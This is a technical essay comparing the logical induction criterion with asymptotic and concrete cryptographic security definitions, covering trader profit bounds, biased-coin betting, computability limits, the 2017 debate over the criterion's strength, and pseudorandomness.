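A trader has one account that stays open forever, so every earlier gain or loss counts towards its net worth. The market's program and the trader's program produce the same output every time, so replaying the market would change nothing, and the definition of exploitation contains no probabilities. It uses a range of plausible worlds instead of an average over keys. The trader's losses must stay within a fixed limit in all of these worlds, but its gains only have to be large in some.

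The adversary has no penalty for a wrong guess, whereas the trader loses money on every mistake. To survive losing runs, a trader with a slight edge has to keep its stakes small, which slows its gains.

Reversing a trader, by selling whenever it buys and buying whenever it sells, is like reversing the guesses of an adversary that is usually wrong. If an efficient trader has limited gains but unlimited losses, the reversed trader exploits the market. Against a logical inductor, an efficient trader with limited gains must therefore also have limited losses. Consider a trader that buys one share of "1+1=3" every day. Once the deductive process has refuted the sentence, the trader loses the full price of a share each day and gains nothing, so the sum of those prices must be finite.

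### How much one trader can win

The criterion allows a reasoner to lose money to any number of traders, as long as each trader's total profit has a limit. It doesn't specify how large these limits may be, but for the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues we can calculate them from their proof.

The algorithm's TradingFirm copies trader number k, with a budget of b dollars, at 2^−(k+b) of its original size. The firm's net worth always stays below $1, and all the copies together can never be down more than $2. Let G be the net worth of trader k with budget b, on some day and in some plausible world. The firm's net worth is then at least 2^−(k+b) × G − 2, and since it is less than 1,

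G < 3 × 2^(k+b).

The firm excludes trader k until day k, so this bound counts only trades from day k onwards. If the trader is never down by as much as b dollars after that, the budget never restricts it, and the bound applies to the trader itself. With a budget of $1, trader 20 can make at most 3 × 2^21 dollars, or $6,291,456, and trader 100 can make at most about 7.6 × 10^30 dollars.

A commenter on the online essay *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* points out that a bound of this kind follows from combining the paper's separate proofs. The commenter compares it to the mistake-bound model in learning theory, where a guarantee limits how many mistakes a learner makes but not when it makes them. For example, a trader might buy a share in the day's theorem whenever the price is below 90 cents, earning at least 10 cents each time. If this trader is number 20 on the list, and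 each theorem it buys is proved before the price is next below 90 cents, then the price can be below 90 cents on fewer than 62,914,560 days after day 20.

No single bound on profit covers all traders, even if each risks only $1. The same commenter explains that a trader's program can contain facts that are hard to compute, and suggests using self-reference to find facts that the market misprices. For example, we can write a million sentences about a distant day n, each true exactly when it is the cheapest of the million on that day, with ties going to the first on the list. Exactly one of them is true. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor learns such relationships, so if n is large enough, the million prices add up to less than $2 and the cheapest sentence costs less than $0.000002. A trader whose program contains n and the number of the true sentence can buy 500,000 shares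 for less than $1, and they will be worth $500,000. It then stops trading, so it doesn't exploit the market. With longer lists, other traders can make any given profit from the same stake.

### Inconsistent prices

We can compare the two tests by calculating how large an error each tolerates. The simplest error is an inconsistency. Suppose the prices of a sentence φ and of "not not φ" differ by d(n) on day n. The trader described earlier buys d(n) shares of the cheaper sentence and sells d(n) of the other, for a sure profit of d(n)² dollars.

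The trader can multiply this trade by 2^n. Writing down the number 2^n takes only about n binary digits, so the trader is still efficient. The larger trade is still free of risk. The trader now earns

2^n × d(n)²

dollars on day n and never loses anything. In a market that meets the criterion its total profit has some limit B, so no single day's profit can exceed B. The difference in price must therefore satisfy

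d(n) ≤ √B × 2^(−n/2),

which is negligible in the cryptographic sense.

If this trader is number 20 on the algorithm's list, the bound for a budget of $1 gives √B ≈ 2,508. The price difference is then at most about a quarter of a cent on day 40 and about 2 × 10^−12 dollars on day 100. A trader can also replace 2^n with a larger factor such as 2^(n²), which takes only about n² binary digits to write down, so the difference has to shrink even faster than the formula implies.

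In this case the logical induction criterion is stricter than the cryptographic standard. An adversary can multiply a small chance of success only by the number of attempts it has time for, which is polynomial, while a trader can multiply its stake by an exponential factor in a single trade. For example, n^(−log n) shrinks faster than one over any polynomial, so a cryptographer would ignore an advantage of that size. A trader facing a price difference that small would earn 2^n × n^(−2 log n) dollars on day n, which grows without limit.

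The same reasoning applies to the price of any theorem the deductive process has published. A trader can wait for publication, then buy 2^n shares on each day n. It can't lose, and its profit on day n is 2^n times the amount by which the price falls short of $1, so the shortfall must shrink at least as fast as a constant times 2^−n. The argument fails before publication because the theorem is still false in some plausible worlds, and a trader who doubled its purchases every day would risk more and more money in them.

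### Slightly biased coins

Most errors in probabilities don't allow a sure profit. Suppose the market offers a series of statements whose truth values behave like independent tosses of slightly biased coins. The nth statement is true with probability 1/2 + e(n), but the market prices each one at 50 cents. The deductive process settles each statement before the market offers the next.

If the bias stays the same forever, a trader can exploit it. Garrabrant and colleagues consider statements that are true with some long-run frequency, such as 51%, and otherwise show no pattern that a trader could detect, even with the help of the market's prices. A trader that buys these statements at 50 cents, and never holds more than one unsettled share, makes about a cent per share in the long run. The price in a logical inductor must therefore approach 51 cents. The theorem doesn't specify how quickly,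 and it allows a constant price of 50 cents if the bias shrinks towards zero. We therefore need to work out whether a trader can get rich from a shrinking bias.

The trader starts with $1 and stakes a fraction f of its current capital on the nth statement. A share costs 50 cents and pays $1, so the capital is multiplied by 1 + f if the statement is true and by 1 − f if it is false. John Kelly showed in 1956 that capital grows fastest in the long run if the bettor maximizes the average growth of the logarithm of capital, which here means setting f = 2e(n). If the bias is 10 percentage points, the trader should stake a fifth of its capital each time.

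The average growth of the logarithm then equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Pinsker's inequality implies that this growth is at least 2e(n)². Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) use the inequality in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, a paper on how forecasters come to agree. For small biases the growth is very close to the bound of 2e(n)². In the example, the growth is 0.0201 and the bound is 0.02. If the sum of e(n)² over all n is infinite, the growth eventually outweighs the random ups and downs, and the trader's capital grows without limit with probability one.

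The strategy depends on staking small fractions. *How powerful are integer-valued martingales?* (Bienvenu, Stephan and Teutsch, 2010) studies gamblers who must bet whole numbers of dollars. It proves that some run of results will leave such a gambler's capital stuck forever, however well the gambler has done so far. Traders can always recover because they may buy any fraction of a share.

If the sum of e(n)² is finite, any strategy that keeps within its capital succeeds with probability zero. The argument starts with fair coins. As *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) explains, no betting strategy can expect to gain or lose in a fair game. The trader's average capital therefore stays at $1, and since its capital is never negative, the chance that it ever reaches C dollars is at most 1/C.

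Small biases make such a success more likely, but only to a limited extent. Let L be the probability of a sequence of results with the biased coins, divided by its probability with fair coins. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a basic result about averages, implies that the chance of any event with the biased coins is at most

√(average of L² × chance of the event with fair coins),

where the average is over tosses of fair coins. For a single coin, L is either 1 + 2e(n) or 1 − 2e(n), so the average of L² is 1 + 4e(n)². For a series of coins, these averages multiply. Their product stays finite exactly when the sum of e(n)² is finite.

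If the bias is 1/n, starting at n = 3, the product is about 4.26. The chance that any strategy ever turns $1 into $1 million is then at most √(4.26/1,000,000), or about 0.2%. For $1 trillion, the bound is about 2 in a million. The bound falls towards zero as the target rises, so the chance that a strategy's money grows without limit is zero.

This is consistent with a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1948, which *Smoothness Estimation for Whittle-Matérn Processes on Closed Riemannian Manifolds* (2024) restates in an appendix. The theorem applies to two infinite sequences of independent experiments, such as tosses of biased coins and tosses of fair coins, where the nth experiment in each sequence has the same impossible results. Either the same events have probability zero in both sequences, or some event has probability one in one sequence and probability zero in the other. For these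 coins, the first case holds when the sum of e(n)² is finite and the second when it is infinite.

The following table compares the two tests for several biases:

| Bias e(n) | Negligible? | Sum of e(n)² | Can a trader's capital grow without limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 if n is a power of 2, otherwise 0 | No | Infinite | Yes |
| 1/√n | No | Infinite | Yes |
| 1/n | No | Finite | No |
| 2^−n | Yes | Finite | No |

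A bias of 1/n would count as a break in cryptography but earns these traders only limited profit. The thousandth coin comes up heads 50.1% of the time. Ten million tosses of it would produce, on average, 10,000 more heads than a fair coin would, while chance typically shifts the count by only about 1,600, so the bias would be obvious. But a trader can bet on that coin only once, and the next coin is slightly fairer. The cryptographic definition counts the bias in full at every n because it uses the probability of winning rather than the result of a single run.

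A negligible bias eventually drops below 1/n, so the sum of its squares is finite. Any bias that makes these traders infinitely rich would therefore also count as a break in cryptography, but some biases that count as a break would not make the traders infinitely rich. The logical induction criterion is thus more lenient than the cryptographic standard for biased coins and stricter for inconsistent prices, because it limits traders' losses. A trader that spots an inconsistency can double its stake every day without risk, but one that bets on a coin with a bias of 1/n should stake only a fraction 2/n of its capital.

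This calculation covers only one kind of bet and is not a theorem about all logical inductors. If the market offered n coins with a bias of 1/n on day n, again settling each before the next, their squared biases would add up to n × 1/n² = 1/n for that day. The sum over all days would be infinite, so a trader could exploit the market. Mathematical statements are also not random, and a trader may find connections between them that independent coins would not have.

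### Prices that never change

In the encryption game, the challenger knows the hidden bit and can always check whether the adversary won, but a trader's gains count even if they come from sentences that nobody will ever settle. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a short online post, derives from this the odd consequence that a trader can exploit any list of prices that never changes, however sensible the prices are.

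The proof uses an infinite list of sentences that the axioms leave completely open, so that every pattern of true and false among them stays plausible forever. Gödel's incompleteness theorem can be used to build such a list in any consistent theory like Peano arithmetic, although a commenter on the post pointed out that the sentences have to be chosen more carefully than in the post's example. The first m sentences have 2^m possible patterns, exactly one of which is true. The prices of the patterns must therefore add up to $1, or a trader could make a sure profit every day by buying or selling one share of each. So at least one pattern costs no more than 2^−m dollars.

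The trader goes through the patterns one a day, first those of length 1, then those of length 2, and so on. For a pattern of length m with price p, it can buy

2^m / max(1, 2^m × p)

shares, which never cost more than $1 in total. The next day it sells them and moves on to the next pattern. Since prices don't change, it gets back exactly what it paid, and it never has more than $1 at risk. When it reaches the cheapest pattern of length 10, it buys 1,024 shares for at most $1. In the plausible worlds where that pattern is true, its net worth that day is at least $1,023. Longer patterns bring higher peaks, so its plausible net worth has no upper limit and it exploits the market.

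The definition of exploitation applies to any sequence of prices, including one that no program can compute. The result therefore covers the prices that a logical inductor approaches in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that these limiting prices are consistent and give a probability to every set of consistent worlds. A reasoner who knew them and used them from the first day would still fail the criterion. The trader cannot exploit the logical inductor itself, because its prices keep changing. A pattern often costs more on the day the trader buys it than on the next day, and the trader's losses from reselling grow without limit.

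The post concludes that the criterion seems too strong. For example, a reasoner might know that the deductive process will never publish anything about the open sentences. Pricing every pattern of length m at 2^−m dollars forever then seems like a perfectly good way to express ignorance, and the trader that supposedly exploits this reasoner never collects any money.

Counting gains in worlds that are merely plausible is also useful because it keeps the price of an open sentence from falling to zero. If the price were zero, prices conditional on the sentence would be undefined, and the reasoner could not later adopt it as a new axiom. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's conditional prices form a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms. The reasoner can even start with no axioms of arithmetic and add those of Peano arithmetic by conditioning.

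The post suggests two ways to weaken the definition of exploitation. One is to count a trader as successful only if the worlds in which its net worth is unlimited have positive total probability under some suitable measure. The other is to require that its net worth in some world tends to infinity, instead of reaching ever higher peaks and falling back in between.

Neither change is enough on its own. Suppose the market prices each pattern of length m at 2^−m dollars. In every world, one pattern of each length is true, so the trader's net worth reaches 2^m − 1 dollars once for each m. Its net worth is therefore unbounded in every world, and the first change does not exclude it. The second change does, because in any given world the trader holds a false pattern on most days and its net worth is −$1. But the comment under the post sketches another trader that the second change does not exclude.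 This trader spends 50 cents on a pattern that costs at most 50 cents, 25 cents on a longer version of the same pattern that costs at most 25 cents, and so on, and it keeps all its shares. In the world where all these patterns are true, its net worth tends to infinity.

If traders received their winnings in cash, the second change would have no effect. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) uses a known method for turning a strategy whose capital has no upper limit into one whose capital tends to infinity. A simple version is to put $1 aside every time the working capital reaches $2. The trader that goes through the patterns one by one can't do this, because the market still pays only $1 for its shares when they would be worth $1,024 in some world.

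Combining the two changes solves the problem, at least if the probabilities of worlds come from the price list itself. If the fixed prices are consistent and every theorem costs $1, the price of each share equals its average value over all worlds, so any trader's average net worth is always zero. Suppose a trader's net worth never fell below −b dollars and tended to infinity in worlds with a total probability of 1%. On some day it would exceed 1,000b dollars in worlds with a total probability of at least 0.5%. These worlds would add more than 5b dollars to the average, and the others could subtract at most b dollars, so the average could not be zero.

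This version would also accept a list that prices an open sentence at zero. The worlds where the sentence is true would have no probability, so gains in them would not count. We can avoid this problem by using a separate measure that gives some probability to every sentence the axioms do not refute. A consistent fixed list would still pass if the price of each sentence were at least, say, a tenth of its probability under that measure. The revised test would also be closer to the cryptographic one, where an adversary gets credit for a lucky guess only in proportion to its probability.

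Even with the change, no fixed list of prices that a program can compute would qualify for Peano arithmetic. A fixed list must price every theorem at $1 and every refutable sentence at $0, since a trader could make a sure profit every day from any other price. A program that computed such prices could distinguish provable sentences from refutable ones, which no program can do.

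## Guarantees that hold only from some unknown point on

Suppose an encryption scheme sends messages unencrypted when the key is shorter than a million bits and uses a secure method for longer keys. This scheme meets the standard definition of security, because the definition limits each adversary's advantage only for keys of at least some length n₀, which may be more than a million bits. Similarly, a logical inductor still satisfies the logical induction criterion if we change its first million price lists to give "1+1=2" a price of 0.

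If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. Garrabrant and colleagues call this closure under finite perturbations. The proof takes a trader that exploits one market and adapts it to the other. The original trader may fail in the new market because its formulas can refer to old prices. For example, a trader might buy a number of shares each day equal to some sentence's price on day 1, so a change to that price would alter all its later trades. The adapted trader's program therefore contains the original prices for the altered days, and its formulas use these instead of the new market's prices. After the last altered day, it makes the same trades as the original trader at the same prices. The two traders' net worths therefore differ by at most a fixed amount, so the adapted trader exploits its market too.

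This proof needs the original prices to fit into a program. They do if each day's list gives a non-zero price to only finitely many sentences, as the algorithm's lists do. With infinite lists, changing a single day's prices can make an unexploitable market exploitable. For example, given a logical inductor, there is for each day n from day 2 onwards a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. A slow program can work out which of these sentences are true. If we change the list for day 1 to price the true ones at $1 and the false ones at zero, a trader can look up the answers there, bet on one sentence at a time and gain at least 50 cents from each bet.

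### Key lengths and dates

In cryptography, n is a key length, and users who want more protection can choose a longer key immediately. In logical induction, n is the day, and to set prices for day 1,000 the algorithm needs the prices for the previous 999 days, because each trader's remaining budget depends on its past gains and losses.

A market set up to skip ahead, by calling its first day "day 1,000,000" and starting with a million traders and all the theorems published by then, could still lose as much to each trader as a market that started on day 1. It would have no record of which traders' bets had paid off.

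Cryptographers can't determine from an asymptotic definition which key length is long enough either, since it only guarantees that n₀ exists, so they use the proofs to work out the key length.

### Turning a reduction into numbers

A concrete security guarantee covers a fixed key length and has the form "no attacker running for time t gains more than advantage ε". Mihir Bellare, Anand Desai, Eron Jokipii and Phillip Rogaway developed this approach for shared-key encryption in 1997. They compared several asymptotically equivalent definitions of security and calculated how much protection is lost in moving from one to another.

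Goldwasser and Micali's proof for long messages shows how such a conversion works. Their scheme encrypts each bit of a message as either a square or a non-square modulo N. Suppose that, for a fixed length of N, no algorithm given the public key but not the secret primes can tell the two kinds of number apart in 2^80 steps with a gap of more than 2^−40. The gap is the difference between the probability that the algorithm answers 1 for a non-square and the probability that it answers 1 for a square.

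Now suppose that an adversary can tell the encryptions of two 1,024-bit messages apart with gap g. We can use it to build a solver for the problem of recognizing squares:

1. The solver receives a number z and runs the adversary, which names two messages, m₀ and m₁.
2. It picks one of the 1,024 positions at random. If the messages have the same bit there, it answers 0 and stops.
3. Otherwise it builds a ciphertext from encryptions of the bits of m₁ before that position, the number z at the position, and encryptions of the bits of m₀ after it.
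4. It gives this ciphertext to the adversary and repeats the adversary's answer, reversing it if m₀ has a 1 at the chosen position.

As in the original proof, the changes in the adversary's behaviour from one position to the next add up to g, so a solver that picks a position at random has a gap of g/1,024.

The solver also has to encrypt the other 1,023 bits. If N has 2,048 bits, this takes fewer than 2^35 steps by the school method. An adversary that runs for at most 2^80 − 2^35 steps therefore gives a solver that stays within the 2^80 limit, so g/1,024 is at most 2^−40 and the adversary's gap g is at most 2^−30, or about one in a billion. For messages of about a million bits (2^20), the same calculation gives 2^−20, or about one in a million. Users who find that too risky can choose a longer N.

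The numbers 2^80 and 2^−40 are unproved assumptions, which cryptographers have to justify by studying the best known attacks. If someone finds a better attack, users can redo the calculation with the new numbers.

Some proofs that are valid asymptotically exclude very little at practical key lengths. Suppose we assume only that nobody can reliably recognize squares within 2^80 steps. Consider an adversary that runs for 2^60 steps and tells two 1,000-bit messages apart with a gap of 0.2. Turning it into a reliable solver takes about 25 million runs, as calculated earlier, or roughly 2^85 steps. This exceeds 2^80, so the solver doesn't contradict the assumption, and the proof doesn't rule out the adversary. In the asymptotic version, 25 million runs would count as an acceptable polynomial loss.

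Cryptography also has a construction whose guarantee starts impractically late. Leonid Levin described a function that is hard to invert if any efficiently computable function is. In one version, the function reads the first log₂ n bits of an n-bit input as a program, runs this program on the remaining bits for a limited time, and outputs the program together with its result. If the shortest program for a hard function has 1,000 bits, the guarantee starts when log₂ n reaches 1,000, which means inputs of 2^1000 bits. Like the logical induction algorithm, Levin's function runs through all programs because nobody knows which ones matter.

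### No computable deadline

In a logical inductor, the price of every theorem approaches $1. In practice, one would want to know a deadline for each theorem and each margin ε, after which the price stays above 1 − ε. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate these deadlines, whichever logical inductor one uses. The result holds for any theory that can describe computations, such as Peano arithmetic.

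The proof assumes that a program can calculate the deadlines and derives a contradiction. Given any sentence φ, run two searches at the same time:

1. Look for a proof of φ. If one turns up, answer "provable".
2. Look for a margin ε and a day n after the deadline for φ and ε on which the price of φ is 1 − ε or less. If one turns up, answer "not provable".

If φ is a theorem, the first search eventually succeeds, and the second never does because the price meets every deadline. If φ is not a theorem, the first search never succeeds. The price of an unprovable sentence must converge to a value below $1, however, because otherwise a trader could exploit the market by selling it. So for some small enough ε, the price stays below 1 − ε from some day on, and the second search succeeds. Together, the searches would decide for every sentence whether it is provable, which no program can do.

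For example, suppose we knew that φ, if provable, would stay above 90 cents from day 1,000 on. If φ cost 85 cents on day 1,001, we would know that it had no proof of any length.

For the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, the difficulty comes entirely from not knowing when a proof will appear. Suppose the deductive process publishes φ on day s, and that number k on the algorithm's list is the trader that waits for this and then buys 2^n shares of φ on each day n. By the profit bound from the last section, on any day n that is at least as late as both s and k, the price of φ must be within

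3 × 2^(k+1−n)

dollars of $1. If k is 1,000 and the sentence is already published, the price on day 1,030 is within about 6 billionths of a dollar.

Anyone with a proof of φ can work out s and k and use them to calculate the deadline. If it isn't known whether φ is provable, a search for s may never end. The price may reach $1 long before publication, as provability induction guarantees for theorems in an efficiently listed series, but this calculation doesn't show when.

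In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) study a related obstacle for single, unchanging sets of probabilities. They start from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's demands that a logic of uncertain reasoning have a language rich enough for science and probabilities that are accessible, ideally computable by a program. In 1982, Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proposed a framework that gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues show that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, because it would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. They then consider a weaker framework based on provability, in which a formula can define suitable probabilities but still no program can compute them.

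A logical inductor has computable prices because it may revise them every day. The limits of those prices are not computable, since they would separate provable sentences from refutable ones. No program can calculate how long each price takes to come within any given margin of its limit, because such a program could be used to calculate the limits.

### Starting points in cryptography

Uncomputable starting points also occur in cryptography. For any computer program M, and any scheme with n-bit keys that can be broken by trying every key, an adversary can begin by simulating M for n steps. If M stops at exactly step n, the adversary tries every key, and otherwise it guesses blindly. It does the slow search for at most one value of n, so it counts as polynomial-time whether or not M ever stops.

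If M stops at step 1,000,000, the adversary breaks the scheme at n = 1,000,000, so its n₀ must be larger than that. If we had a method for calculating n₀ from an adversary's program, we would therefore know how long to run M before concluding that it will never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every M, whether it will ever stop.

Cryptographers can avoid the problem by fixing the key length and a time limit, then bounding the advantage of every attacker that runs within that limit. The adversary built from M needs about 2^1,000,000 steps to break the scheme at n = 1,000,000, far beyond any realistic time limit. The bound holds whether or not anyone can predict when M stops.

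A bound of this kind is uniform, meaning one number applies to all opponents in the class. The asymptotic definitions are pointwise, because each opponent has its own starting point. Provability induction is also pointwise, because no single day works as the starting point for every series of theorems. If the market underprices some theorem on day n, an efficient program can list that theorem for day n and an easy theorem for every other day.

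As the example of the million sentences showed, a uniform limit on the profits of all traders with the same budget is impossible.

### The 2017 dispute

These limits led to a dispute in 2017, when Tarn Fletcher posted the essay *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* to an online research forum on behalf of its author, Rob. Rob accepted the theorems but argued that the criterion was too weak to identify good methods of reasoning, because it rules out infinite profit for an efficient trader from a mistake but doesn't limit how long the market takes to correct it.

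Rob is correct that if we know only that a market is a logical inductor, we know nothing about its prices on any particular day. Closure under finite perturbations makes this especially clear. To illustrate the problem, Rob compared Newton's method, which repeatedly improves a guess at where a function equals zero, with going through all fractions in an arbitrary order. Both eventually get as close to the answer as one likes. For the square root of 2, Newton's method starting from 1 gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.414216, which is correct to within about two millionths. The search through fractions can take arbitrarily long to get that close, depending on their order.

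Vanessa Kosoy, who wrote *Forecasting using incomplete models*, replied that half of theoretical computer science consists of asymptotic results. She saw the algorithm as a proof that some method can satisfy the criterion. She also called Rob's comparison unfair, because a search through all fractions obviously converges, whereas the existence of a logical inductor is not obvious. She was right about this. A slightly stronger criterion would have been impossible to meet, because no market can withstand discontinuous traders or traders with daily advice. But an existence proof does not address Rob's complaint that the criterion permits terrible prices for any finite time.

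Kosoy also argued that asymptotic theory often comes before practical methods. She pointed to learning theory, which guarantees that, for suitable classes of hypotheses, choosing the one with the fewest errors on past data works well in the long run. Finding that hypothesis is computationally hard for neural networks, so people use gradient descent, a faster method whose success nobody could fully explain. Cryptography offers a better precedent, since Bellare and colleagues published their concrete treatment of encryption 13 years after Goldwasser and Micali's asymptotic one. However, Goldwasser and Micali's reductions already contained the quantities needed to make the asymptotic result concrete, such as the message length.

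A commenter named Alex doubted that the precedents applied to logical induction. When someone finds an algorithm that takes n^12 steps, a practical one may well follow, but an exponential-time algorithm gives no such hope if the problem is known to have no polynomial-time solution. Alex thought logical induction resembled the second case, with computability in place of efficiency, because no program can calculate how long to wait for accurate probabilities.

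This is a strong objection to using a logical inductor on arbitrary open conjectures, but a weaker one where answers arrive on a known schedule. Kosoy said she was more interested in forecasting than in formal logic, and a forecaster often learns each result before making the next forecast. In that case, the unknown date of publication is no longer a problem. Rob replied that slow convergence mattered even more in forecasting. He had a point, since a forecaster can get answers promptly and still learn from them slowly.

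The other main disagreement concerned combining traders. The algorithm's TradingFirm exploits a market if any of its traders does, and Kosoy's own construction works similarly. Rob objected that this preserves the traders' ability to exploit a market but not their speed. On any given day, only finitely many traders have joined the firm. He suggested stopping the list of traders at 3↑↑↑3, an enormous number in Knuth's up-arrow notation. The guarantee would then no longer cover every efficient trader, but nobody could observe the difference in a lifetime.

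Kosoy replied that a market that stops at trader N is still protected from the first N traders, and that many of the properties follow from small sets of traders. For example, a single trader is enough to keep the prices in one series of theorems above 90 cents in the long run. The commenter who derived the profit bound added that one trader can enforce consistency among a growing set of sentences, search for proofs in several ways and check many statistical patterns, all at the same time.

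Rob was right that the criterion itself doesn't guarantee speed, but his objection goes too far if applied to the algorithm, because the profit bound limits how often each trader can profit from a mistake. In the earlier example, trader number 20 could make fewer than 62,914,560 purchases of theorems at under 90 cents after day 20. If publication takes up to 100 days, and the trader holds at most one unpublished theorem at a time, each purchase accounts for at most 100 days of low prices. Ignoring the smoothing that continuity requires, there are then fewer than 6.3 billion such days, though the last could still be trillions of years away.

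Kosoy argued that some dependence on the opponent is unavoidable. If two hypotheses make the same predictions for a million days, no person or program can tell them apart before then. Rob answered that this made the order of the hypotheses crucial. Structural risk minimization, a method from learning theory, orders classes of hypotheses by a measure of their flexibility, and this measure appears in the formula for the error. Garrabrant and colleagues allow any computable order, even one that fills the early places with useless traders.

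Kosoy proposed ordering traders by program length, reasoning that simple patterns are more likely to matter. This helps, but the algorithm admits only one trader a day. About a million programs are 19 bits or shorter, so if the shortest go first, the algorithm has admitted nothing longer by day 1,000,000. Rob and Kosoy ended close to agreement, and Rob said he would be interested in results for a well-chosen order.

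### What a numerical version would have to state

A numerical version of the criterion would replace B, the unspecified limit on each trader's profit, with a formula, and would apply up to a given day instead of forever. It could read as follows, where L is the number of bits needed to write down a trader's program and its time limit:

For every trader, budget b and day m, if the trader's net worth stays above −b up to day m in all plausible worlds, it also stays below G(L, b) up to day m.

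Kosoy stated a bound of nearly this form during the dispute. In her setting, the most a gambler can win by day m depends on its budget and the weight the forecaster gives it. If the weight halves with each successive gambler and each successive whole-dollar budget, gambler k with budget b can win at most 2^(k+b+1) dollars. This is a finite-time result because the gambler only has to stay within its budget up to day m.

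To express the bound in terms of program length, we can combine it with her proposal about ordering. Change the algorithm so that on day n it admits every trader with a description of at most n bits, and give a trader with an L-bit description and budget b the weight 2^−(L+b). If no description is the beginning of another, the weights 2^−L add up to at most 1, so the firm can still lose no more than $2. The earlier calculation then gives

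G(L, b) = 3 × 2^(L+b),

counting only trades from day L onwards. A trader with a 100-bit description and a budget of $1 can win at most about 7.6 × 10^30 dollars. In the original algorithm, with traders listed from shortest to longest, it would be somewhere around number 2^100, and the bound on its profit would have about 4 × 10^29 digits.

This bound quickly limits errors that allow risk-free profit. Suppose 1,000 bits are enough to describe the trader that compares φ with "not not φ" and doubles its trades every day. Then the two prices must be within about 2.4 millionths of a dollar of each other by day 1,040. But on that day the changed algorithm would have to consider up to about 2^1,040 traders. No computer could run the market that far, although a cryptographer can generate a 1,040-bit key in an instant.

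A useful numerical criterion would therefore also need to specify how long the market takes to set its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues expected a trade-off between a market's running time and how fast its prices converge, and suggested measuring it as an open problem. Turning a bound on profit into a bound on price errors would also require specifying how soon the deductive process settles the relevant sentences.

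*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) gives a clearer account of running time for a related criterion, for agents that make a series of decisions. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The hypotheses bid in an auction, each up to the limit of its wealth, and the highest bidder determines what the agent does and what reward it expects. The agent then compares the promised reward with the actual one. Each hypothesis receives a small allowance, but one that keeps promising more than it delivers loses its wealth and can no longer win auctions.

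If every hypothesis takes at most about g(t) steps in round t, the agent can meet the criterion in about g(t) × q(t) steps, where q is any function that is quick enough to compute and grows without limit, however slowly. The agent still needs more time than the hypotheses, as a market needs more time than its traders, but the factor q(t) can stay small for a very long time. The theorem bounds the agent's running time only asymptotically, though, and gives no round by which its choices must be good.

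In September 2026, Levine still defined logical induction by the ban on unlimited profit and did not give a numerical version. He did pose a similar problem about programs that each cooperate if they can prove that the other will. The argument that they cooperate relies on Löb's theorem, which says that if a theory proves "if φ is provable, then φ", it also proves φ. Andrew Critch, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, extended the argument to programs that search only for proofs of at most k symbols. Two copies of such a program cooperate if k is large enough, but the argument gives no explicit threshold.

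Levine asks how much longer the proof of φ can be than the proof of "if φ is provable, then φ". A polynomial bound with explicit constants would show how much proof search the programs need. As a first step, he suggests writing two specific programs in a weak proof system and finding the smallest k at which they cooperate.

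## Definitions that lie between the two

Mathematicians have other ways to define when a sequence looks random, or a forecast looks right, to an observer with limited computing time. Some of these definitions use a cryptographic adversary to test a forecaster, and others use a gambler to test a sequence of bits. Comparing them helps show which differences between secure encryption and logical induction are unavoidable and which depend on how the test is set up.

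### Pseudorandom strings

In cryptography, a generator G is a polynomial-time program that stretches a random seed s of n bits into a longer string of m bits, where m is a polynomial in n. The generator is pseudorandom if, for every PPT distinguisher D, the gap

|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(r) = 1]|

is negligible in n, where r is a random string of m bits.

In 1982, Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali set a seemingly weaker requirement, that no PPT predictor given the first bits of the output can guess the next bit with probability more than negligibly above one half. Their generator uses a public prime p and a public number g. It starts from a secret x and repeatedly replaces x with the remainder of g^x after division by p. Each time, it outputs one bit that shows whether x is in the lower or upper half of its range. The bits are unpredictable if nobody can efficiently recover x from the remainder.

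Andrew Yao showed in the same year that the two requirements are equivalent. A good predictor immediately gives a distinguisher, which checks whether the next bit matches the prediction. For the other direction, suppose that a distinguisher answers 1 with probability 0.6 on the generator's output and 0.5 on random strings, and that m is 10,000. As in Goldwasser and Micali's proof for long messages, change a random string into the generator's output one bit at a time, here from left to right. At some step, the probability of the answer 1 must rise by at least 0.00001. If this happens when bit i changes from random to generated, a predictor that has seen the first i − 1 bits can do the following:

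1. Pick a random bit c as a candidate for bit i.
2. Fill the remaining positions with random bits.
3. Run the distinguisher on the whole string.
4. Predict c if the answer is 1, and the opposite of c otherwise.

The predictor's probability of being right exceeds one half by the size of the step. In general, a gap of ε gives a predictor with an advantage of at least ε/m, which is non-negligible if ε is. The order of the bits therefore doesn't matter. If no efficient predictor works from left to right, none works from right to left either, because a distinguisher is given the whole string at once.

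### Pseudorandom questions

Garrabrant and colleagues needed a definition for a single sequence of mathematical statements, which has no seed and no randomness. They test the sequence with weightings, each of which gives the nth statement a weight w_n between 0 and 1. The weights must sum to infinity, so a weighting in effect picks out an infinite subsequence. A weighting is admissible if a polynomial-time program can write it in the formulas that traders use, so w_n may depend continuously on the market's prices up to day n.

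Let t_n be 1 if the nth statement is a theorem and 0 if the axioms refute it. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every admissible weighting, the ratio

(w₁t₁ + … + w_n t_n) / (w₁ + … + w_n)

approaches p as n grows. If an efficient program can list the statements, the price of the nth statement on day n in a logical inductor then approaches p too.

The standard example uses the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. The nth statement is "the digit of π at position Ack(n, n) is a 7". In the function's usual form, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is 3 less than a tower of seven 2s, each the exponent of the one below. The statements stay short, but the deductive process falls far behind in deciding them. If no admissible weighting can pick out a subsequence in which the frequency of sevens differs from 10%, the price of the nth statement on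 day n approaches 10 cents. If the digit were a 7 in 15% of cases with even n, the weighting that selects even n would pick out such a subsequence, and the sequence would not be pseudorandom.

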